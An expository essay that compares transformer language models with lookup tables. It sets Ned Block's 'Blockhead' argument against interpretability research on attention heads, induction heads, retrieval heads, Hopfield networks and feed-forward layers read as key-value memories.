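# Are transformers lookup machines? Attention and feed-forward layers as key-value memories

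## Ned Block's conversational table and the parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models, the programs that write text by predicting one small piece at a time, run on a type of neural network called a transformer. A transformer consists mostly of two components, attention and the feed-forward layer, which alternate many times. Researchers can describe both as memories. Each component takes in a vector (a list of numbers), compares it with a set of other vectors called keys, and returns a blend of the values paired with the matching keys.

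A lookup table is a simpler kind of memory, a list of inputs paired with outputs. The user looks up the output instead of working it out. A phone book and the multiplication table on a classroom wall are both lookup tables.

Philosophers are especially interested in comparing transformers to lookup tables because Ned Block argued in 1981 that a large enough table could carry on any conversation and still have no intelligence. His argument covers today's chatbots if transformers are tables in the sense he meant, but if they are tables only in a looser sense, whether it covers them depends on what that sense includes.

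### A machine that stores every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block made the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He opposed the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, especially the version that grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for an hour or so and tries to tell which is which. On its own, the test is a weak definition of intelligence because the result depends on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, picked out key words such as "father" and answered with stock questions about them, yet his own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

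Block first repairs the definition for his opponents, so that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The word "capacity" keeps the definition from excluding people who are paralysed or playing dumb. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" could be defined without circularity, though he doubts it.

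Block then describes a machine that satisfies the definition. He starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. This set is very large but finite, because English has a finite number of words. He keeps only the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. If the parties take turns, one sentence each, then every even-numbered sentence has to be a reasonable thing to say at that point, while the odd-numbered ones can be anything. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the opening sentence asks for it. A large, well-funded team of programmers writes out the whole list. To keep it convincing, they imagine one definite person throughout, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has asked her to answer silly questions on a teletype.

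The machine's procedure is simple. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches its list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine searches for strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and continues this way until the hour is up. The address of each reply is the entire conversation so far, including the machine's own earlier replies, and in this respect at least a chat model takes the same input.

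Block also gives a more compact version, in which the programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on down a branching tree. Conversations that start alike share a branch, which avoids much duplication but, in Block's view, adds no intelligence. Philosophers usually call the machine Blockhead, but "conversational table" is more descriptive and covers both versions.

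One obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block replies that a counterexample to a definition need only be logically possible. Another is that the table stops working after an hour. Block replies that the programmers could write a table for a test of any length they chose, and that people have limits too, since few humans could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years.

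### Why Block denies it intelligence

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". His first reason, and the one people tend to remember, is that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If the machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without having thought of them. But a radio needs a person at the other end to hear the question, whereas the programmers never hear it and influence the replies only through what they put on the tape beforehand.

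Block rejects the objection that this reasoning would let engineers claim credit for whatever any machine does, since they build every machine. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he thinks, they will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The intelligence would then be the machine's own, as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

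In a footnote, Block gives a second reason, which corrects the first. He says the table is unintelligent because the processing behind its replies is of the most elementary sort, which makes them *mere* echoes, and not simply because they echo somebody else's thought. The machine would be just as stupid if the tape it searched had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

This footnote matters for transformers because nobody writes a transformer's entries by hand. Its numbers start out random, and training adjusts them over a very large number of steps. One could try to treat the people who wrote the training text as the programmers, which seems fair enough when a model recites a passage word for word. For other outputs, it is much less clear who the clever Jones would be. The complaint about elementary processing doesn't require identifying a programmer, since whether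 it applies depends only on what happens inside the transformer.

Block uses the example to argue for psychologism, the general doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do, and everything they would have done if asked different questions, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other have no intelligence at all. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing but does not require any particular kind. To answer critics who might suspect it of chauvinism in favour of brains like ours, Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and who turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. It would be absurd to call them unintelligent for that reason.

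Block says the table lacks "richness" of information processing. He guesses that richness has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and admits that he wishes he could say more. He thinks he doesn't need a fuller account, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one. This works as a refutation, but the paper gives no measure of richness to apply to a new system such as a transformer, about which intuitions are far less settled than they are about a tape and a search routine.

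Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper, suggested counting sensible responses as intelligence only if the system produces them without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, since it places a condition on how the machine works inside. He also thinks the condition would count some unintelligent systems as intelligent. A computer that worked out the path of every particle in your body could predict what you would type, and might need no exponential search to do it, yet Block doubts that it would be thinking your thoughts. He does not finish this argument, but if he is right, a system could be nothing like a table and still lack intelligence. Showing that a transformer is not a table would then remove only one reason to deny that it is intelligent.

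Block is unsure what he would say about human intelligence if people themselves turned out to be lookup tables. He thinks the evidence from cognitive psychology is overwhelmingly against that possibility.

### One token's way through a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* as a translation system with two halves, one to process the source sentence and one to generate the translation. Most language models since then keep only the second half. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the prompt "The cat is on the", which a model might continue with "mat". We can follow the last word of that prompt through the transformer.

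A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The" is a single token, while GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which had 512 numbers in the original transformer. This step is literally a table lookup. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the same token always gets the same row. Training shapes the rows so that tokens with related meanings get similar vectors. The original transformer also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design would encode word order.

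From here on, each position in the text carries a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. What a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

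The first thing to act on the stream is attention, which is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work side by side, eight of them in the original design. At the position of our last "the", a head multiplies the stream vector by one learned matrix to get a query. At that position and at every earlier one, it uses two more matrices to get a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up), and this gives a score that is high when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and after one more matrix multiplication the result goes into the stream. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked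 into matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation is

softmax(QK^T / sqrt(d))V

where K^T is K turned on its side so that the multiplication pairs every query with every key, and d is the length of a key vector (64 in the original). The division by sqrt(d) is housekeeping. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores. Large scores push softmax to extremes where the training signal almost vanishes. A mask also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero, so a head cannot peek at text that comes afterwards.

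In our example, a head might carry information about "cat" or "on" to the last position. Which positions it draws from depends on the queries and keys, and what it carries depends on the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate.

Next comes the feed-forward layer, which works on each position by itself. It multiplies the stream vector x by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple function f, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. In the original transformer, f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero (this function goes by the name ReLU), and the middle stage has 2,048 numbers, four times as many as the stream. Leaving out the constant terms, or biases, that many versions add, the layer is

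f(xK^T)V

in the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They also count parameters. With a stream of width d, the two feed-forward matrices hold 8d² numbers in each layer, against 4d² for attention, so about two-thirds of the numbers in the layers of a typical transformer sit in the part that has the plainer formula.

Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, with six pairs in each half of the original transformer and 96 pairs in GPT-3. A final matrix then turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ideally, "mat" gets a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

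Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with all its layers removed. Each token would go straight from its embedding to the logits, with no information from any other position, so the best the model could learn is to approximate how often each token follows each other token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". That really is a table, compressed into two matrices. A full transformer still has this direct path, and its layers add to the path's output.

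### The two formulas side by side

The two formulas use the same letters because they have the same structure. In both, an input is compared with a set of keys, a function turns the match scores into coefficients, and the output is a sum of values weighted by those coefficients. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in an appendix that the feed-forward layer is a kind of attention over parameters.

They also tested this by replacing every feed-forward layer with an attention layer whose keys and values were trainable numbers. They held the parameter count fixed and trained the model to translate English into German. The ordinary transformer scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The replacement scored 25.5 with 1,536 key-value pairs per head and 25.9 with 512. So one component can stand in for the other with little loss in translation quality, though training took 16 hours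 instead of 12. We learn rather little from this about what an ordinary feed-forward layer does after training. Geva and colleagues make the same point about a similar experiment by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2019.

Geva and colleagues treat each hidden neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer as a memory cell. The neuron's input weights are the key, its output weights are the value, and the number that f returns is the cell's coefficient. They borrow this vocabulary from older "neural memory" designs, whose formula, softmax(xK^T)V, differs only in using softmax in place of f. Recent papers still use this reading. *Locas* (2026), a paper on writing new key-value pairs into a trained model, describes the feed-forward layer as a soft look-up table and attention as a contextual one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a little more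 guarded and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

The word "contextual" marks the biggest difference between the two. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are part of the weights, so they are fixed in training and are the same for every prompt. Attention computes its keys and values anew from the current text, so it can retrieve only what the prompt, or the model's processing of it, has supplied.

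A soft lookup returns a weighted mixture of values. If a query scores 2 against one key and 0 against another, softmax gives their values weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores are 10 and 0, the weights are about 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the head effectively returns a single value. Exact lookup is therefore a limiting case of attention, and a head can be close to that limit on one input and far from it on the next.

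The two functions also behave differently when no key matches. Softmax weights sum to one, so an attention head always returns a weighted average of the values, even when every score is low. If the scores are all equal, it returns the plain average. In a feed-forward layer with ReLU, if every score is negative, every coefficient is zero and the layer adds only its bias to the stream.

The formulas correctly describe a transformer in terms of keys and values, but they leave open what it retrieves and how the retrievals fit together. Concluding from them that a transformer merely looks things up would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy, which is to describe a system in deflationary terms and conclude, with no further evidence, that it cannot have some cognitive capacity. Similarly, describing a piano as a collection of hammers that strike strings doesn't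 show that it can't produce harmony.

### Four questions

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) frames the present dispute as one between two views. One side holds that language models work at least partly by processing internal representations, which are states that stand in for features of the world or of the text and guide behaviour accordingly. The other holds that they work entirely by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up". Millière and Buckner think that language models are more than Blockheads, but they propose treating the lookup table as a null hypothesis, the deflationary explanation that evidence has to refute. They borrow this method from comparative psychology, where researchers try to explain an animal's behaviour by reflexes or simple conditioning before they credit it with anything cleverer.

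We can't test whether transformers are lookup machines without knowing what that hypothesis predicts, and "lookup" can mean many things, from a phone book to a softmax over a thousand keys. Four questions help distinguish them.

1. Was the answer already there before the question came? In the conversational table it was, word for word. In a transformer something was certainly in the weights beforehand, and the difficulty is to say whether it was the answer or only material from which the model could make one.

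2. Does the address have to match exactly, or does a partial match count? If the interrogator misspells a word, Block's machine needs a separate string with the same misspelling in it, and the programmers have to have written that string. Keys that match by degree can respond to both spellings, because the two inputs may produce similar vectors.

3. Does one retrieval finish the job? At each turn of Block's conversation a single search produces the complete reply. A transformer has many layers, and what one layer adds to the stream can become part of the query for the next. Using the result of one step as the input of another is composition, and a system that composes can reach answers that no single entry contains. How much of this trained models actually do is a matter for experiment.

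4. What happens to an input with no entry? Block's example sidesteps this, since by stipulation the programmers have covered everything that anyone could type within the hour. An ordinary table has gaps, and at a gap it returns nothing, or a default. A system that matches by degree can interpolate, which means that it produces an output for the new input by blending or extending what it has stored for similar ones. The output may be good or it may be rubbish. The way to find out is to build inputs that the training data cannot have contained and see what the model does with them.

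## An attention head that finds a word in its context

An attention head is the smallest part of a transformer that might count as a lookup machine. Suppose the context has three items, and a head's query scores 4 against the first item's key, 1 against the second and 0 against the third. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 58.3. The resulting weights are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

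What the head returns also depends on the values. Let these be the short vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10).

| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | (9.5, 0.6) |
| 12, 3, 0 | 0.9999, 0.0001, 0.000006 | (10.0, 0.0) |
| all equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (6.7, 6.7) |

When the scores are tripled, the head comes very close to looking up the first value. Training can triple the scores just by tripling the numbers in the query matrix. Neither the plain average in the last row nor (9.5, 0.6) equals any of the three stored values.

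So a head can return something that its memory does not contain, although the novelty is limited. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, each number in the output lies between the smallest and the largest of the corresponding numbers in the values. No set of scores would make this head return (12, 0). An average can still carry new information. If the value is 1 at every comma and 0 everywhere else, a head with equal weights returns the proportion of tokens that are commas, and a later layer that has the length of the text could turn this into a count. No single item in the context contains that number. (This shows what a head could do, and is not evidence that trained models contain comma counters.)

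A key's weight also depends on how many other keys compete with it. Against a thousand keys with a score of 0, a key with a score of 4 gets a weight of only about 0.05, because the thousand small contributions add up. With a score of 12, it gets 0.99. A head that retrieves almost exactly one value on a short prompt may therefore return a mixture of many values on a long one, unless its scores are well separated.

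### A table of word triples

Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers, which let them multiply out the weights and read off what each head does. They describe each head in a one-layer model as a look-up table of triples, each made up of an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next token. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the logit of "mind".

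Even this table is unusual. The head can't set each three-way combination independently, because separate matrices control where it attends and what it carries. If it makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. A printed list of triples would avoid them but need far more room, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples.

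In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 mostly copied earlier tokens. But a head in such a model copies a token only where the training statistics make that token plausible, because it cannot use how the token appeared earlier in the prompt.

### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

The models with two attention layers developed what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If each word is one token, a model with an induction head continues the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat", as a person probably would.

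This takes two heads. The first is a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At every position, it attends one step back and adds information about the previous token to the stream. The stream at "sat" then contains the fact that the preceding word was "cat".

The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "cat", it forms a query that represents "cat". Its key matrix turns the record that the first head left at each position into a key, so the key at "sat" means "preceded by cat". This matches the query, so "sat" gets a high weight. The value at "sat" then carries the identity of "sat" to the end of the prompt, where the head's output raises the logit of "sat". At the next step, the current token is "sat" and the matching key is at "on", so the model can continue repeating the whole sentence.

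A single layer can't do this, because its key at "sat" reflects only "sat" and its position. The first head's result has to become part of the second head's keys, which is composition in the sense of our third question. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which the first head attends to the earlier copy of the present token and retrieves that copy's position. The second head then uses this position as an address, shifting it forward by one and attending there.

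If the current token has not occurred earlier in the text, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues describe attend to a special token at the start. The value vectors of such tokens are small, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens, followed by the same sequence again. The induction heads still worked, although statistics about which word usually follows which are useless on such text. Olsson and colleagues conclude that an induction head follows a rule rather than a memorised table of word sequences. It can continue "A B … A" with B even for pairs that never appeared in training.

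One can nevertheless describe the rule itself as a set of small tables. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, treat each weight matrix W as a sum of stored pairs of vectors,

W = α₁u₁v₁^T + α₂u₂v₂^T + …

where each α is the strength of one association. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so multiplying u₁^T W v₁ gives back roughly α₁, and a pair that the matrix does not contain gives roughly zero. In their version of an induction head, which they adapt from Bietti and colleagues, the key matrix of the second head holds one association for each token that can begin a repeated pattern. It links the token to the mark that the previous-token head leaves on its successor. The output matrix holds one association for each token in the vocabulary.

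For a vocabulary of the size above, that is around 50,000 entries per matrix to cover 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens. The mechanism counts as a rule because it covers so many pairs with so few entries. Wang and Sato also find that when their model encodes relative positions, the mechanism doesn't switch on for tokens that were absent from training. This doesn't contradict the test with random sequences, because that test used familiar tokens in a new order.

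Their analysis also covers prompts that conflict with what the model learned in training. In a two-layer model with an induction head and a feed-forward layer that holds word-pair frequencies, the logit of each candidate is a term from the context plus the logarithm of the stored frequency. A low frequency in training therefore lowers a continuation's logit, even if that continuation has just appeared in the prompt.

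### Do induction heads cause the behaviour?

A head may look as if it is copying and yet have no influence on what the model predicts. Olsson and colleagues tried to find out with 34 transformers, which they examined at many points during training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from having more of the text to go on, by comparing a model's loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th. (Loss is a penalty that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.)

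Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Before the rise, the models gave a typical token at position 500 at most about 1.16 times the probability of one at position 50. Afterward, the ratio was about 1.5. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after seeing it once, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley". We would expect the second change if the models had begun to rely on copying.

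Two things that appear together may have a common cause, such as a general ability to combine layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues gave each head one more trainable number, which mixed each token's key with the previous token's key. This supplied the shifted keys that normally require an earlier head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

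They also removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For models with feed-forward layers, they consider the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. They did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

Later experiments have filled part of the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head from models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on synthetic sequences to chance. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Feed-forward layers also contribute to the copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026)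 reports that silencing the top induction head of a 70-million-parameter model lowered a copying score by 1.41, while silencing the feed-forward layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16.

Induction heads also explain less of what people usually mean by in-context learning, where a model is given a few worked examples and has to do the next one. Across 19 language tasks in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), this ability depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples share, such as giving the opposite of a word, rather than a token to copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared three models, and in all of them removing function-vector heads hurt performance on such tasks more than removing induction heads did, though both kinds contributed.

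Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "April frog: 0". The label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. For "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", though only "grey bird" shares a word with it. The same head also copies random repeated tokens, so it meets the strict definition of an induction head. To handle these lines, Block's table would need a separate entry for "January bird" after every possible list of examples. The head's keys for "January bird" and "April fish" must instead be similar, and the earlier layers have to produce that similarity.

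### Recall from short lists and long documents

Researchers also use a task called associative recall to study retrieval from context in isolation. The model sees pairs such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, followed by C, and should answer 3. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) found that single-layer transformers failed at this task regardless of size or training time, while two-layer transformers could learn it, as expected if the solution is an induction head.

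In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to trace how models solve this task. They trained small models on lists of 32 pairs. All but the narrowest transformer gave the right answer a probability of almost 100%. When they replaced the relevant key in the list (the first C, in our example), the probability fell to about 5%. They then restored the original activity at a single position in the input to the second layer. Restoring it at the 3 brought the probability back to almost 100%, whereas restoring it at the first C or the final C left it near 5%. So by the input to the second layer, the position of the 3 holds the information that C came before it. An induction head needs the information at that position.

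They also tested state space models, which compress the text into a running summary of fixed size. Mamba, the best known of these, reached 90%, but most of its trained versions brought the association directly to the final position within a single layer. Two systems can do almost equally well on this task while processing the text differently, and a test of their answers alone would not reveal the difference. Block's psychologism is about this sort of difference, although matching letters to digits does not make either system a candidate for intelligence.

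In full-size language models, the corresponding components are retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues first identified. In the method described by *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), the experimenter hides a sentence with the answer (a "needle") among unrelated passages and asks a question about it. The experimenter then scores each head on how often it performs a copy-and-paste operation while the model writes out the needle. According to *DySCO* (2026), less than 5% of heads score highly, and these perform "explicit token lookup and copy-paste". *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports Wu and colleagues' finding that removing these heads makes recall from long texts collapse.

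This is about as close as attention gets to looking up a name in a phone book, but the method of selection exaggerates the resemblance, because a score for literal copying picks out heads that copy literally. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that such a score may miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning when the model then paraphrases it.

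In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), models with fewer but wider heads, and so longer queries and keys, retrieved better from long texts than other models of the same size. They had about as many retrieval heads as the other models, despite having fewer heads in total. Longer keys leave more room to keep thousands of items apart, and the calculation with a thousand competing keys suggests this would help. But attention patterns were only part of the explanation, because the models with wider heads also adapted their embeddings and feed-forward layers better during training on long texts.

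### A pattern memory and a weighted average

The formula for attention has relatives outside language modelling. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and restores a whole pattern from a damaged copy, rather as a person recalls a song from a few notes. Each update lowers a quantity that Hopfield called energy, and the stored patterns lie at its low points. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a modern version with the update rule

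new state = X softmax(βX^Tξ)

where ξ is the current state, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and β sets how sharply the network prefers the best match. If we treat the state as a query and the patterns as keys, set β to 1/sqrt(d) and multiply the result by a value matrix, we get the attention formula. Multiplying all the scores by three, as in the table above, is the same as tripling β.

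The equivalence comes with theorems about when retrieval works. The number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. A single update usually lands very close to the right pattern, which matters because a transformer layer performs only one. The error shrinks exponentially as the pattern becomes better separated from the others. The network also averages patterns as part of its normal behaviour. When patterns are too similar to separate, it settles on the average of a cluster of them, and when none stands out, it settles near the average of all of them.

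Ramsauer and colleagues used this to sort the heads of BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions at once. They counted how many of a head's largest weights are needed to add up to at least 0.90. In our example, one weight is enough for scores of 4, 1 and 0, and equal scores need all three. In BERT's lower layers, many heads needed more than half of all the tokens in the text. In the middle layers, a good number of heads needed no more than a thirty-second of the tokens, while others averaged widely. Most heads in the last layers fell in between. Fetching a single item was therefore only one of the things BERT's heads commonly did, though the proportions may differ in today's chat models.

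Attention resembles a Hopfield network less closely than the formulas suggest. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states the correspondence for a single head whose projection matrices leave their inputs unchanged. A Hopfield network returns a cleaned-up version of its query, whereas a transformer learns different matrices for queries, keys and values, so it can match one thing and return another. The induction head needs this to match "cat" and return "sat". The comparison has still been useful to engineers. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives a new attention layer from a more general Hopfield network, of which standard attention is a limiting case.

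Attention can also be read as what statisticians call kernel smoothing. To estimate the price of a house, you can average the prices of houses that have sold, giving more weight to those most like yours. The kernel is the function that turns resemblance into weight. In attention, the keys correspond to descriptions of the sold houses, the values correspond to their prices, and the kernel is e raised to the power of the score. If all the keys have the same length, the weights fall along a bell curve as the distance between query and key grows. Ramsauer and colleagues make the same connection when they fill the memory with training examples, so that softmax returns an average of the examples' labels weighted by similarity.

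A kernel smoother keeps all its data and only takes weighted averages, yet it can give a sensible price for a house that has never been on the market. Block's programmers would have had to enter that house in advance. On this reading, the answer to our fourth question is clearly that attention interpolates. But the estimate is only as good as the descriptions of the houses. If they record the colour of the front door and leave out the floor area, no choice of kernel will make the estimate reliable. In a transformer, the queries and keys serve as the descriptions, and the model has to learn what they should contain rather than having a person choose, as an estate agent would.

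### Who works out the address?

A head makes its keys and values afresh from each prompt, which is one reason someone might call attention computation. Each head also learns its own standard for what counts as a match, which can differ from that of other heads in the same layer. A previous-token head attends to the token one step back, whatever it is, so it routes information without searching for anything. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), sorts the known types of head into four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying things in the context, reasoning, and preparing the output. These stages come from an account of human problem solving, so the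 labels are an analogy, but the variety of the heads doesn't depend on it.

A defender of the lookup view can accept all of this and reply that ordinary lookups compute their addresses too. Many programs keep their data in a hash table. To find an entry, the program runs the key through a formula that gives the number of a storage slot, then reads that slot. It can also add new entries while it runs. A contacts app that finds a phone number this way is still looking it up, even though it calculates which slot to read.

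Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, built transformers in which each attention head is literally a dictionary of this kind. The head computes queries and keys from the stream with learned matrices, as usual, but keeps only the sign of each number. It then returns the value of the most recent key that matches the query exactly, or zero if there is none. If a key occurs twice, the new value overwrites the old one, whereas softmax would blend the two. Brösamle trained such models with up to 834 million parameters. The larger ones predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers slightly more than half their size, but were clearly worse at finding a piece of information planted in a long text.

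Strict lookup can therefore do much of what attention does, but it needs a considerably larger model. Some of the extra size may be due to the training method, which Brösamle considers a first attempt. With keys of 64 signs, hardly any query matches a key exactly at the start of training, so the heads return zeros and the model learns poorly. Brösamle therefore began with a soft version of the lookup and gradually made it strict. Even a transformer that ends up with exact lookups seems to need partial matches while it learns.

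The reply from hashing is right about the last step of a head. Once the head has its queries, keys and values, it only has to compare, weigh and add, which is hardly richer than the search that Block's machine performs on its tape. But the reply leaves out that the head's addresses have to reflect meaning. An ordinary hash function scatters its inputs regardless of what they mean, so two spellings of a name usually end up in unrelated slots. In the example with months and animals, "January bird" and "April fish" need similar addresses, and "grey bird" needs a different one. Before the head can match them, something has to establish that January is a month and that a bird is an animal. If this counts as computing an address, then computing the address is the part of the task that takes any understanding, and the dispute is then about the layers that do it.

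A transformer can be more than a lookup table even if every head performs a lookup. Brösamle proves that a transformer with exact-match heads can simulate a word-RAM, a standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer, if it can write out intermediate steps as text. The heads serve as the computer's memory, fetching the latest contents of an address, while the other layers work out what to store and which address to read next.

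## What individual feed-forward neurons respond to and write

Attention heads build their queries and keys partly from what earlier feed-forward layers have written. If those layers are only lookup tables, then the queries and keys come partly from tables too. The key-value formula can't show whether the layers are only tables, because it holds for any weights, including random ones. Geva and colleagues therefore examined a trained model to find out which texts match a memory cell's key and which words its value makes more likely.

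The transformer's inventors had likened the feed-forward layer to attention, and *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) merged the two. It removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention head extra key-value pairs that stay the same for every text. A single softmax weights these pairs together with those from the context. The 36-layer model, with 114 million parameters, predicted the characters of Wikipedia text as well as a more conventional transformer with 209 million. Without the extra pairs it did much worse, though it also had only a third as many parameters. Replacing ReLU with softmax in an ordinary feed-forward layer worked less well than combining the fixed pairs with those from the context.

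### The texts that excite a cell most

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. The model has 247 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 memory cells, for a total of 65,536, and the researchers picked ten at random from each layer.

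For each of these 160 cells, the researchers ran the training set through the model and recorded the cell's coefficient for every prefix of every sentence. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and showed them to graduate students in language processing. The students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic. Each cell had one annotator.

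The students found at least one pattern for every cell, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. These are some of the cells:

| Layer | Pattern | One of the top prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last word is "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, last word is "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
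| 10 | Something is part of something else | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends in a range of times | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television programmes | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the top prefixes often shared their last word. Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upward. To check this without relying on human judgement, the researchers took 1,600 cells and deleted one token at a time from each cell's top 50 prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

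Very different sentences can therefore match the key of a cell near the top of the model. As with the head that matched "January bird" to "April fish", most of the computation happens in the layers below, which must produce a vector representing the topic before the cell can respond to it.

### The words that a cell promotes

A cell's value is a vector of the same length as the residual stream. Geva and colleagues read it as a prediction by multiplying it by the model's final matrix, which turns the stream into logits. This ranks all of the roughly 270,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If the cell were an entry in a table, we would expect its key to match some text and its value to favour the word that came next.

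"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compared each value's top token with the word following the prefix that most strongly activated its key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose, reaching 3.5%. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, so the keys and values are clearly related, but even in the best layer the tokens differed in more than 96% of cells.

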